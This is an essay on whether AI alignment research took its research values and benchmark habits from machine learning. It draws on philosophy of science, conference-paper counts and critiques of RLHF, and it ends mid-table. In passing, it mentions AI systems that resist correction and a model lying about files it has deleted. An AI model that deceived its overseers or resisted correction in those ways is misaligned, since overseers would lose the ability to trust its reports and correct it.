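*Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* responds to a more pessimistic argument by the philosopher Samir Okasha, who applies Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, to scientific criteria. If each criterion supplies only a ranking, no rule that meets certain desirable conditions can combine the rankings into one. Suppose three models finish in the order X, Y, Z on accuracy, Y, Z, X on speed, and Z, X, Y on generality. X then beats Y on two of the three criteria, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so a majority vote can't put them in order. Leaderboard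 makers can avoid this problem by averaging numerical scores, but then they have to choose how much weight to give each criterion.

Kuhn's argument alone does not involve politics, because a chemist might have purely scientific reasons for caring more about weights. Longino brings politics in with *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, which compares Kuhn's list with one drawn from feminist writing about science: empirical adequacy, novelty, attention to differences between things, mutual interaction, applicability to human needs, and diffusion of power. Novelty here means departing from accepted frameworks, which is nearly the opposite of inventing a new method for an old benchmark.

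Longino mainly disputes the idea that Kuhn's criteria are always purely cognitive. Economists who treat a household as a single actor, represented by its head, get a simple theory that hides the separate interests of the other members. Simplicity would be a reason to believe the theory only if the world were simple, and that claim needs its own support. When a simple theory and a more complicated one fit the data equally well, choosing the simple one can help preserve a social arrangement without any evidence in its favor.

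Johnson's example of the same problem is the sleeping pill Ambien. American regulators approved it in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, and about twenty years later researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should. Treating everyone as a version of one standard patient was simple but false, and better trials would have revealed that without any appeal to social values. The household example therefore supports Longino's case better than the pill does. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* cautions that calling scientific criteria "values" suggests that scientists choose them as freely as people choose their personal values. Criteria can leave room for judgment without making every choice a matter of taste.

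### The cost of being wrong

Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, and it holds however one sorts the criteria.

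Johnson applies it to a program that detects human shapes. If the program turns on office lights, 75 percent accuracy is a nuisance but acceptable. If it stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians, it has to be nearly perfect. The reasoning also applies to individual decisions. Suppose the program gives a probability p that a shape is a person. Let M be the cost of missing a person and F the cost of a false alarm. Stopping the car has the lower expected cost when pM > (1 − p)F, which means when

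p > F / (F + M).

If missing a person and stopping needlessly are equally bad, the car should stop when the probability that someone is in its path is above 50 percent. If missing a person is 999 times worse, it should stop when that probability is above 0.1 percent. Plain accuracy counts both mistakes the same, so a developer who maximizes it has in effect judged them equally bad.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this and answered that settling on a probability means accepting a hypothesis about how strong the evidence is. Critics think this confuses having a degree of confidence with performing an act. Steele agrees with the critics in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, but reaches a conclusion similar to Rudner's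 for scientists who advise governments. The dispute matters less for most machine learning programs because, as Johnson says, they go on to classify cases and don't just report probabilities.

COMPAS, a program that American judges use to estimate whether defendants will commit further crimes, is a borderline case because it only reports risk scores. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica analyzed more than 7,000 uses and found that the program falsely labeled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Researchers then showed that several reasonable definitions of fairness generally conflict. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, a program flags as high risk 60 percent of those who will reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group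 it correctly flags 30 people and wrongly flags 20, so 40 percent of the 50 people who won't reoffend get a false label. In the second it correctly flags 12 and wrongly flags 8, so only 10 percent of the 80 who won't reoffend do. Making the false-label rates equal would mean giving up one of the other two equalities, and no accuracy figure can determine which one to give up.

### How far the argument reaches

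Johnson concludes that algorithms used to make decisions about people cannot be value-free even in principle. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft from December 2025, thinks Johnson reaches this conclusion too quickly. Data alone never single out one general conclusion, so every learning program needs further assumptions, but engineers can choose these because they believe them to be true. An engineer who assumes that a handwritten seven shifted slightly to the left is still a seven is trying to read digits correctly, which involves no obvious social value. Sterkenburg also treats the loss function, the formula that determines how much each kind of error counts, as part of the problem statement, which is set before any learning begins.

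Sterkenburg accepts that non-scientific judgments are unavoidable in practice. In 1989, the developers of an early digit reader trained it on zip codes from mail that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office. They had to judge that this mail was representative enough for their purpose, and the system later failed on some unfamiliar styles of handwriting. They also used squared error instead of counting mistakes, because their training method needed a smooth function.

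For benchmarks, it makes little difference whether the loss function belongs to the problem or to the learning, because a benchmark states a problem and includes a scoring rule. If values enter when people frame problems, they also enter when people design benchmarks. Sterkenburg's criticism therefore doesn't refute the claim that values enter the measures, which can be true even if nobody had a political motive. The annotated papers show which measures the field uses, and the worked examples show that reasonable alternatives can produce different winners.

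### Whether the measures concentrate power

Dotan and Milli give a historical account of how a measure might carry social choices. In 2012 a program called AlexNet won the annual ImageNet competition with an error rate of 16.4 percent, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. It was the only entry that used deep learning, which relies on neural networks with many layers. By 2014 nearly all the entries used it. One research team had already won four computer vision competitions with deep learning between May 2011 and September 2012, but those wins had much less effect. This complicates the usual explanation that deep learning took over simply because it was better.

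Dotan and Milli think the size of ImageNet was important to deep learning's success. The 2010 competition had about 1.46 million images in 1,000 categories, while its better-established rival, PASCAL VOC, had 19,737 images in 20. Deep learning typically does best with large amounts of data and computation, and other methods often do better with less. After 2012, more researchers came to believe that progress would come from scale. Companies built software and chips for deep learning, which made it even more attractive. Researchers also increasingly judged methods under the conditions that suited deep learning, which favored it further.

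This favors whoever can afford the data and hardware. Dotan and Milli argue that the problem would remain even if hardware became cheap. They compare it to golden rice, a crop genetically modified to supply vitamin A. Even cheap golden rice would make farmers more dependent on a supplier than local crops rich in the vitamin would. Such dependence undermines what Longino calls diffusion of power, a value that favors research people can use and take part in without expensive equipment or specialized expertise.

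Birhane and colleagues argue more broadly that machine learning research defines its top values in ways that benefit the already powerful, for instance by taking very large datasets for granted. They also found that 80 percent of the papers with university authors came from elite universities, but they say only that the presence of these universities and of large technology companies is consistent with values that centralize power.

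Large models may also have spread because they worked and made money, in which case companies would have built them regardless of what researchers praised in their papers. Dotan and Milli note that software from Facebook and Google made deep learning models much easier to build, so more people may now be able to take part while depending on fewer suppliers. "Power" can also mean a company's share of leading papers, its control of hardware or its political influence, and these need not rise together.

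Reading research papers is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right, because papers show what authors praise and not what happens as a result. A better test would compare benchmarks in similar research areas, some that limit how much computation entrants can use and some that don't, and track who produces the leading results over several years. If smaller groups did markedly better under the limit, that would be good evidence that the choice of measure affects who can compete.

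## What inheritance would mean, and the evidence on shared venues and people

Similarities between alignment research and machine learning research, however many, can't show that one field shaped the other. An alignment researcher who reports that a new training method beats the previous best by three points may have picked up the habit from machine learning. But anyone who builds a tool has to show that it works better than the old one, so the researcher might have written the same sentence without ever meeting a machine learning researcher.

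### What could pass over

Carryover is the passing of research values from machine learning into alignment research. It requires that machine learning researchers held a value first, that alignment researchers hold it now, and that alignment researchers would hold it less if they had never had contact with machine learning. Reading papers can establish the first two conditions. The third is a causal claim and needs a comparison, for instance between alignment researchers who face machine learning reviewers and those who don't.

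Stated values, operationalizations and institutions can each pass over without the others. "Institutions" here means venues, reviewers, employers and funders.

| What might pass over | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated values | Alignment papers praise performance, generalization, efficiency and novelty about as often as machine learning papers do, and more often when written for machine learning conferences | Alignment papers justify themselves mainly by the harm they help prevent, wherever they appear |
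| Operationalizations | Alignment researchers measure safety with machine learning's averages, baselines and benchmarks even when better evidence is within reach | Alignment researchers rely on their own kinds of evidence, such as proofs or studies of systems in use |
| Institutions | Most alignment work passes through machine learning's conferences, employers and funders | Most of it passes through separate channels with their own standards |

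A paper could open with the risk of human extinction and then report average accuracy on a multiple-choice test. Its stated value would come from alignment research, and its way of measuring that value from machine learning. Someone who read only introductions would miss this, although the score probably affects which method other people adopt more than the introduction does.

Shared institutions are the easiest of these to observe, but they are the weakest evidence of inheritance. Values could spread from machine learning to alignment research through a shared conference, but researchers can also publish at one for years and keep their own priorities.

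Stated values are hard to study for a different reason. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss a simple account on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. If that were right, machine learning's stated values could never fully displace the aim of preventing harm, because a paper without that aim would not belong to the field. They argue that the account is in tension with how safety researchers and organizations think and talk. The account also makes counting values circular, because researchers who select safety papers by their stated aim will find that aim in every paper they select.

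### The argument for carryover

The usual suspicion, written out as an argument, goes like this:

1. Alignment researchers publish and find jobs in places where machine learning's values rule.
2. Those places reward work that fits the values.
3. The rewards affect what alignment researchers study and how they measure it.
4. So machine learning's values pass into alignment research.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) takes the 2022 counts by Birhane and colleagues as a sign that the AI community may be predisposed to produce evidence that plays up AI's benefits relative to its harms. That may be true of the community as a whole, but the result doesn't automatically transfer to alignment researchers. The 2022 sample consists of influential machine learning papers, and alignment researchers are the people in the community whose job is to look for harm.

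### Where safety papers appear

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) is the most recent large count. It covers 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main programs between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning and AI in general, three cover language processing, and three specialize in ethics and society. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second pass with a longer prompt removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side note. The safety class covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, so it is broader than alignment research.

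Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 percent of accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. Most of the growth came after 2023, with the count rising from 160 that year to 580 in 2024. Silva checked the labels by running a second language model on samples of the papers. The two models' labels agreed closely on which papers to keep in the first pass (kappa of 0.89), but only moderately on whether safety or ethics was a main concern (kappa of 0.46). The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but the growth is more reliable because the counts before and after the second pass rose together.

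Some of the growth may come from researchers changing topics. Under Silva's rules, a study of attacks on an image classifier counts as reliability, while a similar study of a language model counts as safety. A machine learning researcher who switched from image classifiers to chatbots could therefore enter the safety count without learning anything about alignment. Such switches would make the growth weaker evidence of new concern about safety, but they would also be a very direct way for machine learning's habits to enter the field.

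Silva also reports that 97.1 percent of the safety papers appeared at the seven machine learning and language conferences. Because those conferences published 97.5 percent of *all* the papers in the study, this is not strong evidence of shared institutions. Safety papers made up about 3.1 percent of the papers at the seven conferences and 3.7 percent at the three ethics conferences, so safety researchers did not favor machine learning conferences any more than their size would predict. By contrast, only 65.8 percent of ethics papers appeared at the seven.

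More basically, the percentage can't show how much alignment research never reaches a conference, because Silva studied ten conferences and left out workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports. A good deal of alignment research seems never to reach one. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes safety researchers who publish first, or only, on the web forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Transformer's main funder also pays for much of the field. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in this field.

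David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities give these reasons for not publishing at machine learning venues: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they are too busy, or they don't know how to write machine learning papers. The last reason counts against the carryover argument, because people who don't know how to write such papers have presumably not absorbed the field's criteria for them.

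The field also has its own ways of recruiting and training people. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They trace its founding ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future; and the study of threats to human survival. The community sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Machine learning conferences have a direct role only in some of the research papers.

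Funding follows a similar pattern. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to powerful AI. Donors with ties to effective altruism also fund several programs that train new alignment researchers.

The first premise is therefore true of a large and growing body of published safety work, but not of the whole field. Employers probably link safety researchers to machine learning more strongly than conferences do, since someone who never submits a paper to NeurIPS may still work with machine learning engineers every day. Ahmed and colleagues note that members of the community have spread through the technology industry, universities and policy organizations, and Transformer finds that AI companies and nonprofits increasingly do the work that universities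 once did.

### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, studied people instead of papers. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, again from 2020 to 2025, and searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. On a hand-labeled test set, the safety keywords matched 41.3 percent of the irrelevant papers and the ethics keywords matched 56 percent, so they used a language model to remove papers whose main contribution was in neither field. This left 6,442 papers. Two human annotators checked a sample of the model's decisions and agreed closely with them.

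In the study, 83.1 percent of co-author ties connect two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. If people chose collaborators without regard to field, the figure would be about half, so the separation looks large. But it depends on who counts as a safety researcher. The study used a language model to select papers and then labelled them by keyword. A paper is pure safety if it contains only safety keywords, pure ethics if it contains only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. Authors are labelled the same way, based on all their papers together. The safety keywords include "validation", "testing" and "honesty", and the ethics keywords include "copyright" and "transparency", so an incidental use of one of these words can change a label.

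By this method, 51 percent of the authors with at least two papers are mixed. Only 27 percent are pure safety and 22 percent pure ethics. It is hard to square a majority of mixed authors with two sealed camps, and the published percentages suggest what happened. Among the ties of safety researchers, 73.5 percent stay within safety, and among those of ethics researchers, 68.2 percent stay within ethics. For every tie that crosses between the two, there are then 0.735 / 0.265 = 2.77 ties within safety and 0.682 / 0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. The share of ties that don't cross is

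(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1 percent,

which is exactly the reported figure. The arithmetic leaves no room for ties to mixed authors. Either the calculation dropped those authors, in which case it ignores half the people in the network, or it assigned each of them to one side, in which case the "safety" and "ethics" groups contain many people who work on both.

Other results in the study point to a real but smaller gap. Within five steps along co-author ties, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are shuffled at random. The figure for pairs of ethics researchers is slightly lower, at 15.0 percent. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few people connect the two fields, since the best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between them. But the figure is 86.4 percent with shuffled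 labels, so this concentration is mostly a feature of the whole network and has little to do with safety and ethics.

The definition of safety matters at least as much as the network statistics. Among the papers that appear in both studies, Silva found 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller classify as safety. Silva classifies only 27.3 percent of these as safety and most of the rest as reliability or general machine learning, because Roytburg and Miller use a broader definition that includes robustness. Under that definition, much safety research resembles machine learning because it is ordinary machine learning research labeled as safety.

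The study's main limitation as evidence on carryover is that it measures the distance between safety and ethics rather than between safety and machine learning. A gap between safety and ethics would fit equally well whether safety researchers had joined machine learning or formed a separate group. The useful number would be the share of safety authors who also publish ordinary machine learning papers, before or after their safety work. Roytburg and Miller took most of their papers from public bibliographies that list every author, so someone could calculate this share without collecting much new data.

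### What machine learning venues reward

The evidence for the second premise is mostly indirect. Besides the 2022 counts, interviews by Bhatt and colleagues give some detail about how reviewers' tastes influence authors. Five of the ten interviewees described some communities as strongly biased toward quantitative evidence, and one named machine learning and computer vision as fields that value technical contributions and numbers. However, the introductions of machine learning papers don't contain more quantitative evidence than those in other areas of computer science. The amount does vary less from paper to paper, which Bhatt and colleagues interpret as a sign of a strong norm.

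Safety papers at the same conferences are similar in this respect. Silva found that 93.8 percent of them rely on automated metrics, compared with 68.5 percent of ethics papers. About 1 percent of the safety papers study people, 0.8 percent draw on deployed systems and 0.4 percent audit a system. Each of these approaches is at least five times as common among ethics papers.

This is the best available evidence that machine learning's operationalizations are common in safety research. But Silva coded methods only for safety and ethics papers, so the most important comparison, with general machine learning papers at the same conferences, is missing. The subject matter also explains part of the difference, since a researcher who studies how a model represents facts internally has no obvious reason to recruit participants.

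One objection to the premise is that machine learning researchers say they want more safety work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey in which 68 percent of AI and machine learning researchers thought the field should give safety a higher priority, up from 47 percent in a similar survey in 2016. The growth Silva measured shows that reviewers do accept such work. But the survey described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. A reviewer can favor all of that and still insist on a baseline and a margin of improvement over it. Machine learning venues seem open to safety as a topic, but it is unclear which kinds of evidence about it they accept.

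Accepted papers alone aren't enough to answer that question. If safety researchers rarely submit studies of deployed systems, the absence of such studies reflects choices researchers made before review. Someone would have to compare accepted papers with rejected ones on similar topics.

The evidence on stated values points in a different direction from the evidence on methods. Silva reports that 11.3 percent of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8 percent of ethics abstracts. Silva's measure suits the study's purpose of showing that AI safety ignores harm to Black communities. But it is a poor comparison for the 2022 finding that 98 percent of machine learning papers never mention possible harm, because it excludes mentions of "harmful content" in general and of catastrophic risk, which alignment researchers tend to worry about. Silva's finding that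 37 percent of safety abstracts frame no harm at all is a better comparison, and it implies that most of them do frame some harm. The two studies count different things, but a field that had simply taken over machine learning's stated values would probably not produce that result.

### Whether rewards change what people study

The third premise has the least evidence. Rewards can lead people to change their work, but they can also change who stays in the field without changing anyone's work. If students who love benchmarks go to machine learning conferences and students who love philosophy go elsewhere, conference papers end up full of benchmarks even though nobody has changed their mind. The research looks the same in both cases, but the difference matters for anyone who wants to fix the problem, because new review criteria might change what existing authors write but would not bring back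 people who left years ago.

The topics of ethics papers can differ strongly by venue. According to Silva, almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML are about privacy, which is well suited to mathematical definitions and guarantees. At two of the specialized ethics conferences, papers are spread across governance, participation and accountability, topics that machine learning conferences rarely publish. Reviewers may have pushed ethics researchers toward privacy, or privacy researchers may have submitted their work where reviewers understood it.

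Agent foundations, the most theoretical part of alignment research, is another suggestive case. It studies what it means for an ideal agent to reason and act well. Silva reports that this kind of work, together with other alignment theory, fell from 17.6 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025 and "almost disappeared". But the number of theory papers hardly changed, going from 6 of 34 to about 8 of 1,282. Their share fell because the rest of the field grew enormously. The figures therefore don't show that anyone gave up theory for work that can be ranked on benchmarks, although newcomers clearly chose other topics.

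The most direct testimony about employers comes from a former OpenAI employee, who told Transformer anonymously that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers before publication, and that this "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". By this account, expected rewards changed what researchers chose to work on, as the premise requires. But this is one account from one company, and most of the feedback concerned public image, so it doesn't show the company passing on the research values of machine learning, such as accuracy or novelty.

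The special journal issue that includes the paper by Ahmed and colleagues makes a broader claim, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that industrialists' "power, wealth, and ideology" appear to constrain what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications. If so, the constraint affects both fields, and alignment research need not have inherited it from machine learning.

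### Other explanations for the resemblance

One rival explanation to inheritance is that every engineering field measures performance. Bridge builders test loads and drug companies compare new pills with old ones, and neither got the practice from machine learning. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) takes a similar view. It reviews 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety, from a search that ended in November 2023. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, for example classifiers that fail when some training labels are wrong. The most common type of contribution is an algorithm tested on data. One cluster of papers concentrates on robustness to noise, generalization and accuracy, two of which are also among the top values found in 2022. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare this with reliability engineering and conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older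 work on safe technology.

The way they selected papers produced some of this result. Their search terms were variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", and a search for "robust" in machine learning turns up many papers about noise. They also excluded papers too specific to one application to offer broader lessons, which favors generality. And they required each paper to state a need for safe AI, so the review can't show whether safety papers have drifted from that aim.

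Aviation safety depends heavily on investigating accidents and monitoring aircraft in service. If AI safety had grown mainly from older safety engineering of this kind, we would expect far more than 0.8 percent of papers to draw on deployed systems. The low figure is more consistent with machine learning's tradition of testing on fixed datasets. But AI companies hold most of the records of how people use their systems, and outside researchers who can't get those records may use benchmarks because they have nothing else.

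A second rival explanation is that companies' product needs drive both fields. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* quotes a critic, Dai, saying that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". RLHF is a plausible example, given its part in ChatGPT's success. Companies also had ties to most of the influential machine learning papers from 2018 and 2019. If companies push both fields toward measurable improvements in the same models, the fields will resemble each other because of that common cause, without either inheriting its values from the other.

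The growth of safety topics partly fits this. Work on attacks, defenses, safeguards and training models to behave rose from 18 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 60 percent in 2025, and any company with a public chatbot needs such work. Interpretability, the effort to explain what happens inside a model, fits less well because its commercial use is less obvious, yet it is the largest single topic, at 34.9 percent of safety papers over the whole period. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes its popularity to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers", according to Transformer. If he is right, rewards are still steering research, but they come from a company's leaders and grantmakers, and conference reviewers play little part.

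The third alternative explanation is the field's own origins. Transformer traces modern alignment research to the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years ago, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought related ideas to academics. Krueger says most academics considered the subject "very fringe" until quite recently. These origins can't explain why alignment papers would resemble machine learning papers. They could support the idea of carryover, because a field that began elsewhere and came to resemble machine learning as contact increased is more likely to have taken something from it than a field that resembled it from the start. But effective altruists also favor measurement. They try to find the causes where effort does the most good, and forecasting is one of the community's main activities, so some of the numbers in alignment papers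 may come from effective altruism.

These explanations can all be partly true, and they suggest different remedies. If conference reviewers pass on the values, new review criteria would help. If companies drive both fields, such criteria would have little effect unless the companies' incentives changed too. If any sensible engineer would measure the same things, only bad measurements may need fixing.

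### The comparison that would settle it

No one seems to have applied the 2022 annotation scheme to alignment papers. The nearest attempt is *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, which Birhane co-wrote. It annotates 94 papers for what they take *human* values to be, not for which research values they appeal to. Jiang and colleagues' count across computer science does not report alignment research separately.

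A useful study would need at least three groups of texts from the same years: alignment papers from machine learning conferences, alignment work that appeared only on forums or nonprofits' websites, and ordinary machine learning papers. Annotators would label the research values in each, and also record what the authors measured, since stated values and operationalizations may diverge. The explanations predict different results:

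- If conferences pass on the values, alignment papers at conferences should resemble machine learning papers, and forum posts should resemble them much less.
- If the resemblance comes from engineering in general, forum posts that propose and test a method should look like conference papers that do the same.
- If products are the cause, work by company employees should stand out wherever it appears.

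Groups of 100 texts each would be enough to detect a large difference but not a subtle one. For a value that appears in about half the texts, the gap between two groups of that size has to exceed roughly 14 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The annotators would also have to measure their own agreement, because published accounts of the 2022 work disagree about it. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) gives a kappa of 0.61 for the values, while the 2022 study itself gives 0.45. For a quick first look, researchers could run the public phrase lists of Jiang and colleagues on thousands of alignment abstracts, though lists made for computer science as a whole might miss ways of talking about safety that are specific to alignment.

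A clear difference between forum posts and conference papers might exist only because different people write them. Comparing texts by the same people would avoid this problem. Alignment researchers sometimes publish a result on a forum before they submit it to a conference. Annotators could collect such pairs, as Bhatt and colleagues did with introductions, and mark what the authors added and removed. They could also ask the authors whether they ran any new experiments because they expected reviewers to demand them. If authors regularly added baselines and leaderboard results for the conference, and cut the explanation of which danger the work addresses, that would be direct evidence that machine learning reviewers change how alignment researchers present and test their work.

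## How alignment papers treat human values

Alignment papers usually cite a harm as their motivation, so alignment research can't have inherited machine learning researchers' habit of not mentioning harm. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that one of the main motives was concern that autonomous systems may behave unpredictably, resist correction or change what people value. About a quarter of the papers cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on superintelligence. If alignment research did inherit machine learning's values, they are more likely to appear later, when researchers turn harm and value into something they can measure.

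In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained chatbots in several ways and asked people to judge whether each answer was harmless. The "harmless rate" was 64 percent for the starting model and 88 percent for the best one. This figure gives every answer the same weight, as an accuracy score does, so it can't distinguish a small harm from a large one, and an insult counts as much as working instructions for making a poison.

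### What 94 papers mean by "human values"

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, by Smart, Ahmed, Kay, Tobin, Shrishak and Birhane, is the most direct study of this step. The team began with four "seed" papers that each have more than 1,000 citations, including OpenAI's paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions. They then collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite the seeds, sorted them by citations, and discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, which left 94 papers.

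Two of the authors read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, choosing between two options or "not applicable". The hardest question to state is whether a paper describes values thinly, as something to calculate with, or thickly, as part of people's lives in a particular society. For example, a respect score from 1 to 7 is a thin description, and an account of how people in one village show respect to their elders is a thick one.

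| Finding | Share of papers | Annotators agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.54 |
| Lets preferences stand in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Does not say whose values | 91% | 80.1% | 0.30 |
| Uses utility maximization | 87% | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| Describes values thinly | 66% | 52.8% | 0.24 |
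| Treats values as static | 53% | 51.0% | 0.13 |

A paper uses utility maximization if it represents what people want as a number and trains the system to make that number as large as possible, as RLHF does with the reward score. 9 percent of the papers base values on principles instead of preferences. The papers' criteria for which answer is better vary widely. One paper lists being helpful, humorous, concise and sycophantic among the preferences to optimize for.

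OpenAI's "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" acknowledges that its training method aligns GPT-3 with the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

Leaving human values undefined is not always a fault. One paper in the sample argues that researchers don't have to settle the philosophical questions about human values before they can align a superhuman research model well enough to avoid a catastrophe. That seems right, since stopping a model from lying about files it has deleted doesn't require a theory of the good life. But the missing definition matters more when a developer advertises a product as aligned with human values in general. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for its archives based on such a claim, which nobody had independently evaluated.

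### How far to trust the counts

All four seed papers concern training models on human feedback or preferences, and researchers who cite them are likely to be doing the same, so the choice of seeds partly determined the 82 percent in advance. It also makes three of the findings nearly the same, because almost any paper that uses RLHF will count as treating values as measurable, as preferences and as something to maximize. Smart and colleagues say the 87 percent is unsurprising for this reason. A sample built from four works of moral philosophy would look quite different. The answers to the questions about definitions and about whose values count depend less on the seeds, so they are more informative.

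Low agreement among the annotators is a bigger problem. The text reports agreement of around 85 percent overall, but the rows of the published table average about 70 percent. On whether a paper defines values, two annotators who each answered "no" 79 percent of the time would agree on 67 percent of papers by chance, and the annotators actually agreed on only 75 percent. If the 79 percent is an average of the annotators' answers, then both found no definition in roughly two thirds of the papers, both found one in fewer than a tenth, and they disagreed on the remaining quarter. So most of these papers probably don't define values, but the exact share is uncertain. On whether values are static, the annotators agreed only about half the time, roughly what chance would produce, so the 53 percent figure is best ignored.

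The study's figures on human raters are hard to reconcile. It reports that 29 of the 94 papers give the number of people who rated answers, and that 77 percent of the papers with human raters don't. If the 29 are the other 23 percent, about 126 papers would have used human raters, which is more than the whole sample. The charts pool all annotators' answers, so the 29 may be a count of completed forms instead of papers. Agreement between annotators on this question was also barely above chance (kappa 0.06), although whether a paper gives a number is among the most factual questions they answered. I wouldn't quote either figure until someone recounts.

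Smart and colleagues say that they don't claim to have built an objective survey, and that annotators with different backgrounds are not interchangeable. That is a fair description of interpretive work, but it limits what readers can conclude from the percentages. The study also shares a method and a critical outlook with the 2022 study, which Birhane led, so it doesn't confirm the earlier findings in the way that a study by unconnected researchers would.

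The review by McKinlay and colleagues is a useful check because it did not start from papers on preference training. They searched an academic database for work published up to November 2023, added papers from the reference lists, and read 85 of the 172 papers in full. They too found that authors use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably and most often represent them with utility functions. They found less research on which values to choose than on how to instill them. The tendency that Smart and colleagues describe is therefore not just a result of the papers they started from.

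The review can't confirm the 79 percent because it included only papers that tried to define value alignment. It also relied on a single coder, so there is no measure of agreement between coders. Its database leaves out most workshops and many computer science conferences.

The reviewed papers differ sharply from machine learning research in their lack of shared tests. Researchers mostly invented their own scenarios or reused their earlier ones, so nobody could compare one method with another. In one scenario, an agent learns to put a bag of rubbish in the bin and not in another agent's path. McKinlay and colleagues regard the lack of shared tests as a weakness and would like the field to develop some. At least in this older and more academic part of alignment research, people were already reducing values to utilities but had not adopted machine learning's habit of competing on benchmarks.

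### The spread of "helpful, honest, harmless"

Many researchers adopt existing values instead of choosing their own. In 2021 a paper from Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and in 2022 the company published a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. Smart and colleagues call the "helpful, honest and harmless" formula dominant in their sample. They name five papers that train or test models on the dataset and five more that adopt the formula as a guiding principle.

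They don't give a total, and two of their four seeds are the papers that introduced the formula and the dataset, so the sample was bound to include papers that follow them. But the dataset has lasted. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, November 2026) still uses it to test how helpful its models are.

In practice, the dataset also has separate parts for only two of the formula's three terms, helpfulness and harmlessness. Honesty has no score of its own. Lee and colleagues explain that people judged the helpful part by which answer was more informative and honest. If an answer was more informative but less honest, the dataset records only whether people preferred it.

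Sharing a dataset saves money and, like keeping an old benchmark, makes results comparable. But in this case the shared data also determine what "helpful" means for everyone who downloads them. Smart and colleagues recommend reading the conversations themselves because many (they don't say how many) are largely nonsensical and require a person to pick the less absurd of two answers.

### Preferences as a stand-in for values

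*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough critique of this practice. It objects to what it calls the preferentist approach, which assumes that people act to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximize expected utility, and that an aligned system satisfies one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

Their basic complaint is that a preference carries very little information. In the question about the South African president, for example, it records which answer the person chose but not why. A system that knows only the choice will have trouble predicting what the same person would want in a new situation where the correct answer is the short one.

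People also can't always rank their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and still not consider them equally good. If they were equally good, adding $100 to one should make it the better choice, but for most people it wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

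Further difficulties appear when researchers combine many people's choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that RLHF then works like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option credit for every rival it beats. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A, and that each pair appears equally often in the data:

| Answer | Share of comparisons won | Average |
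|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
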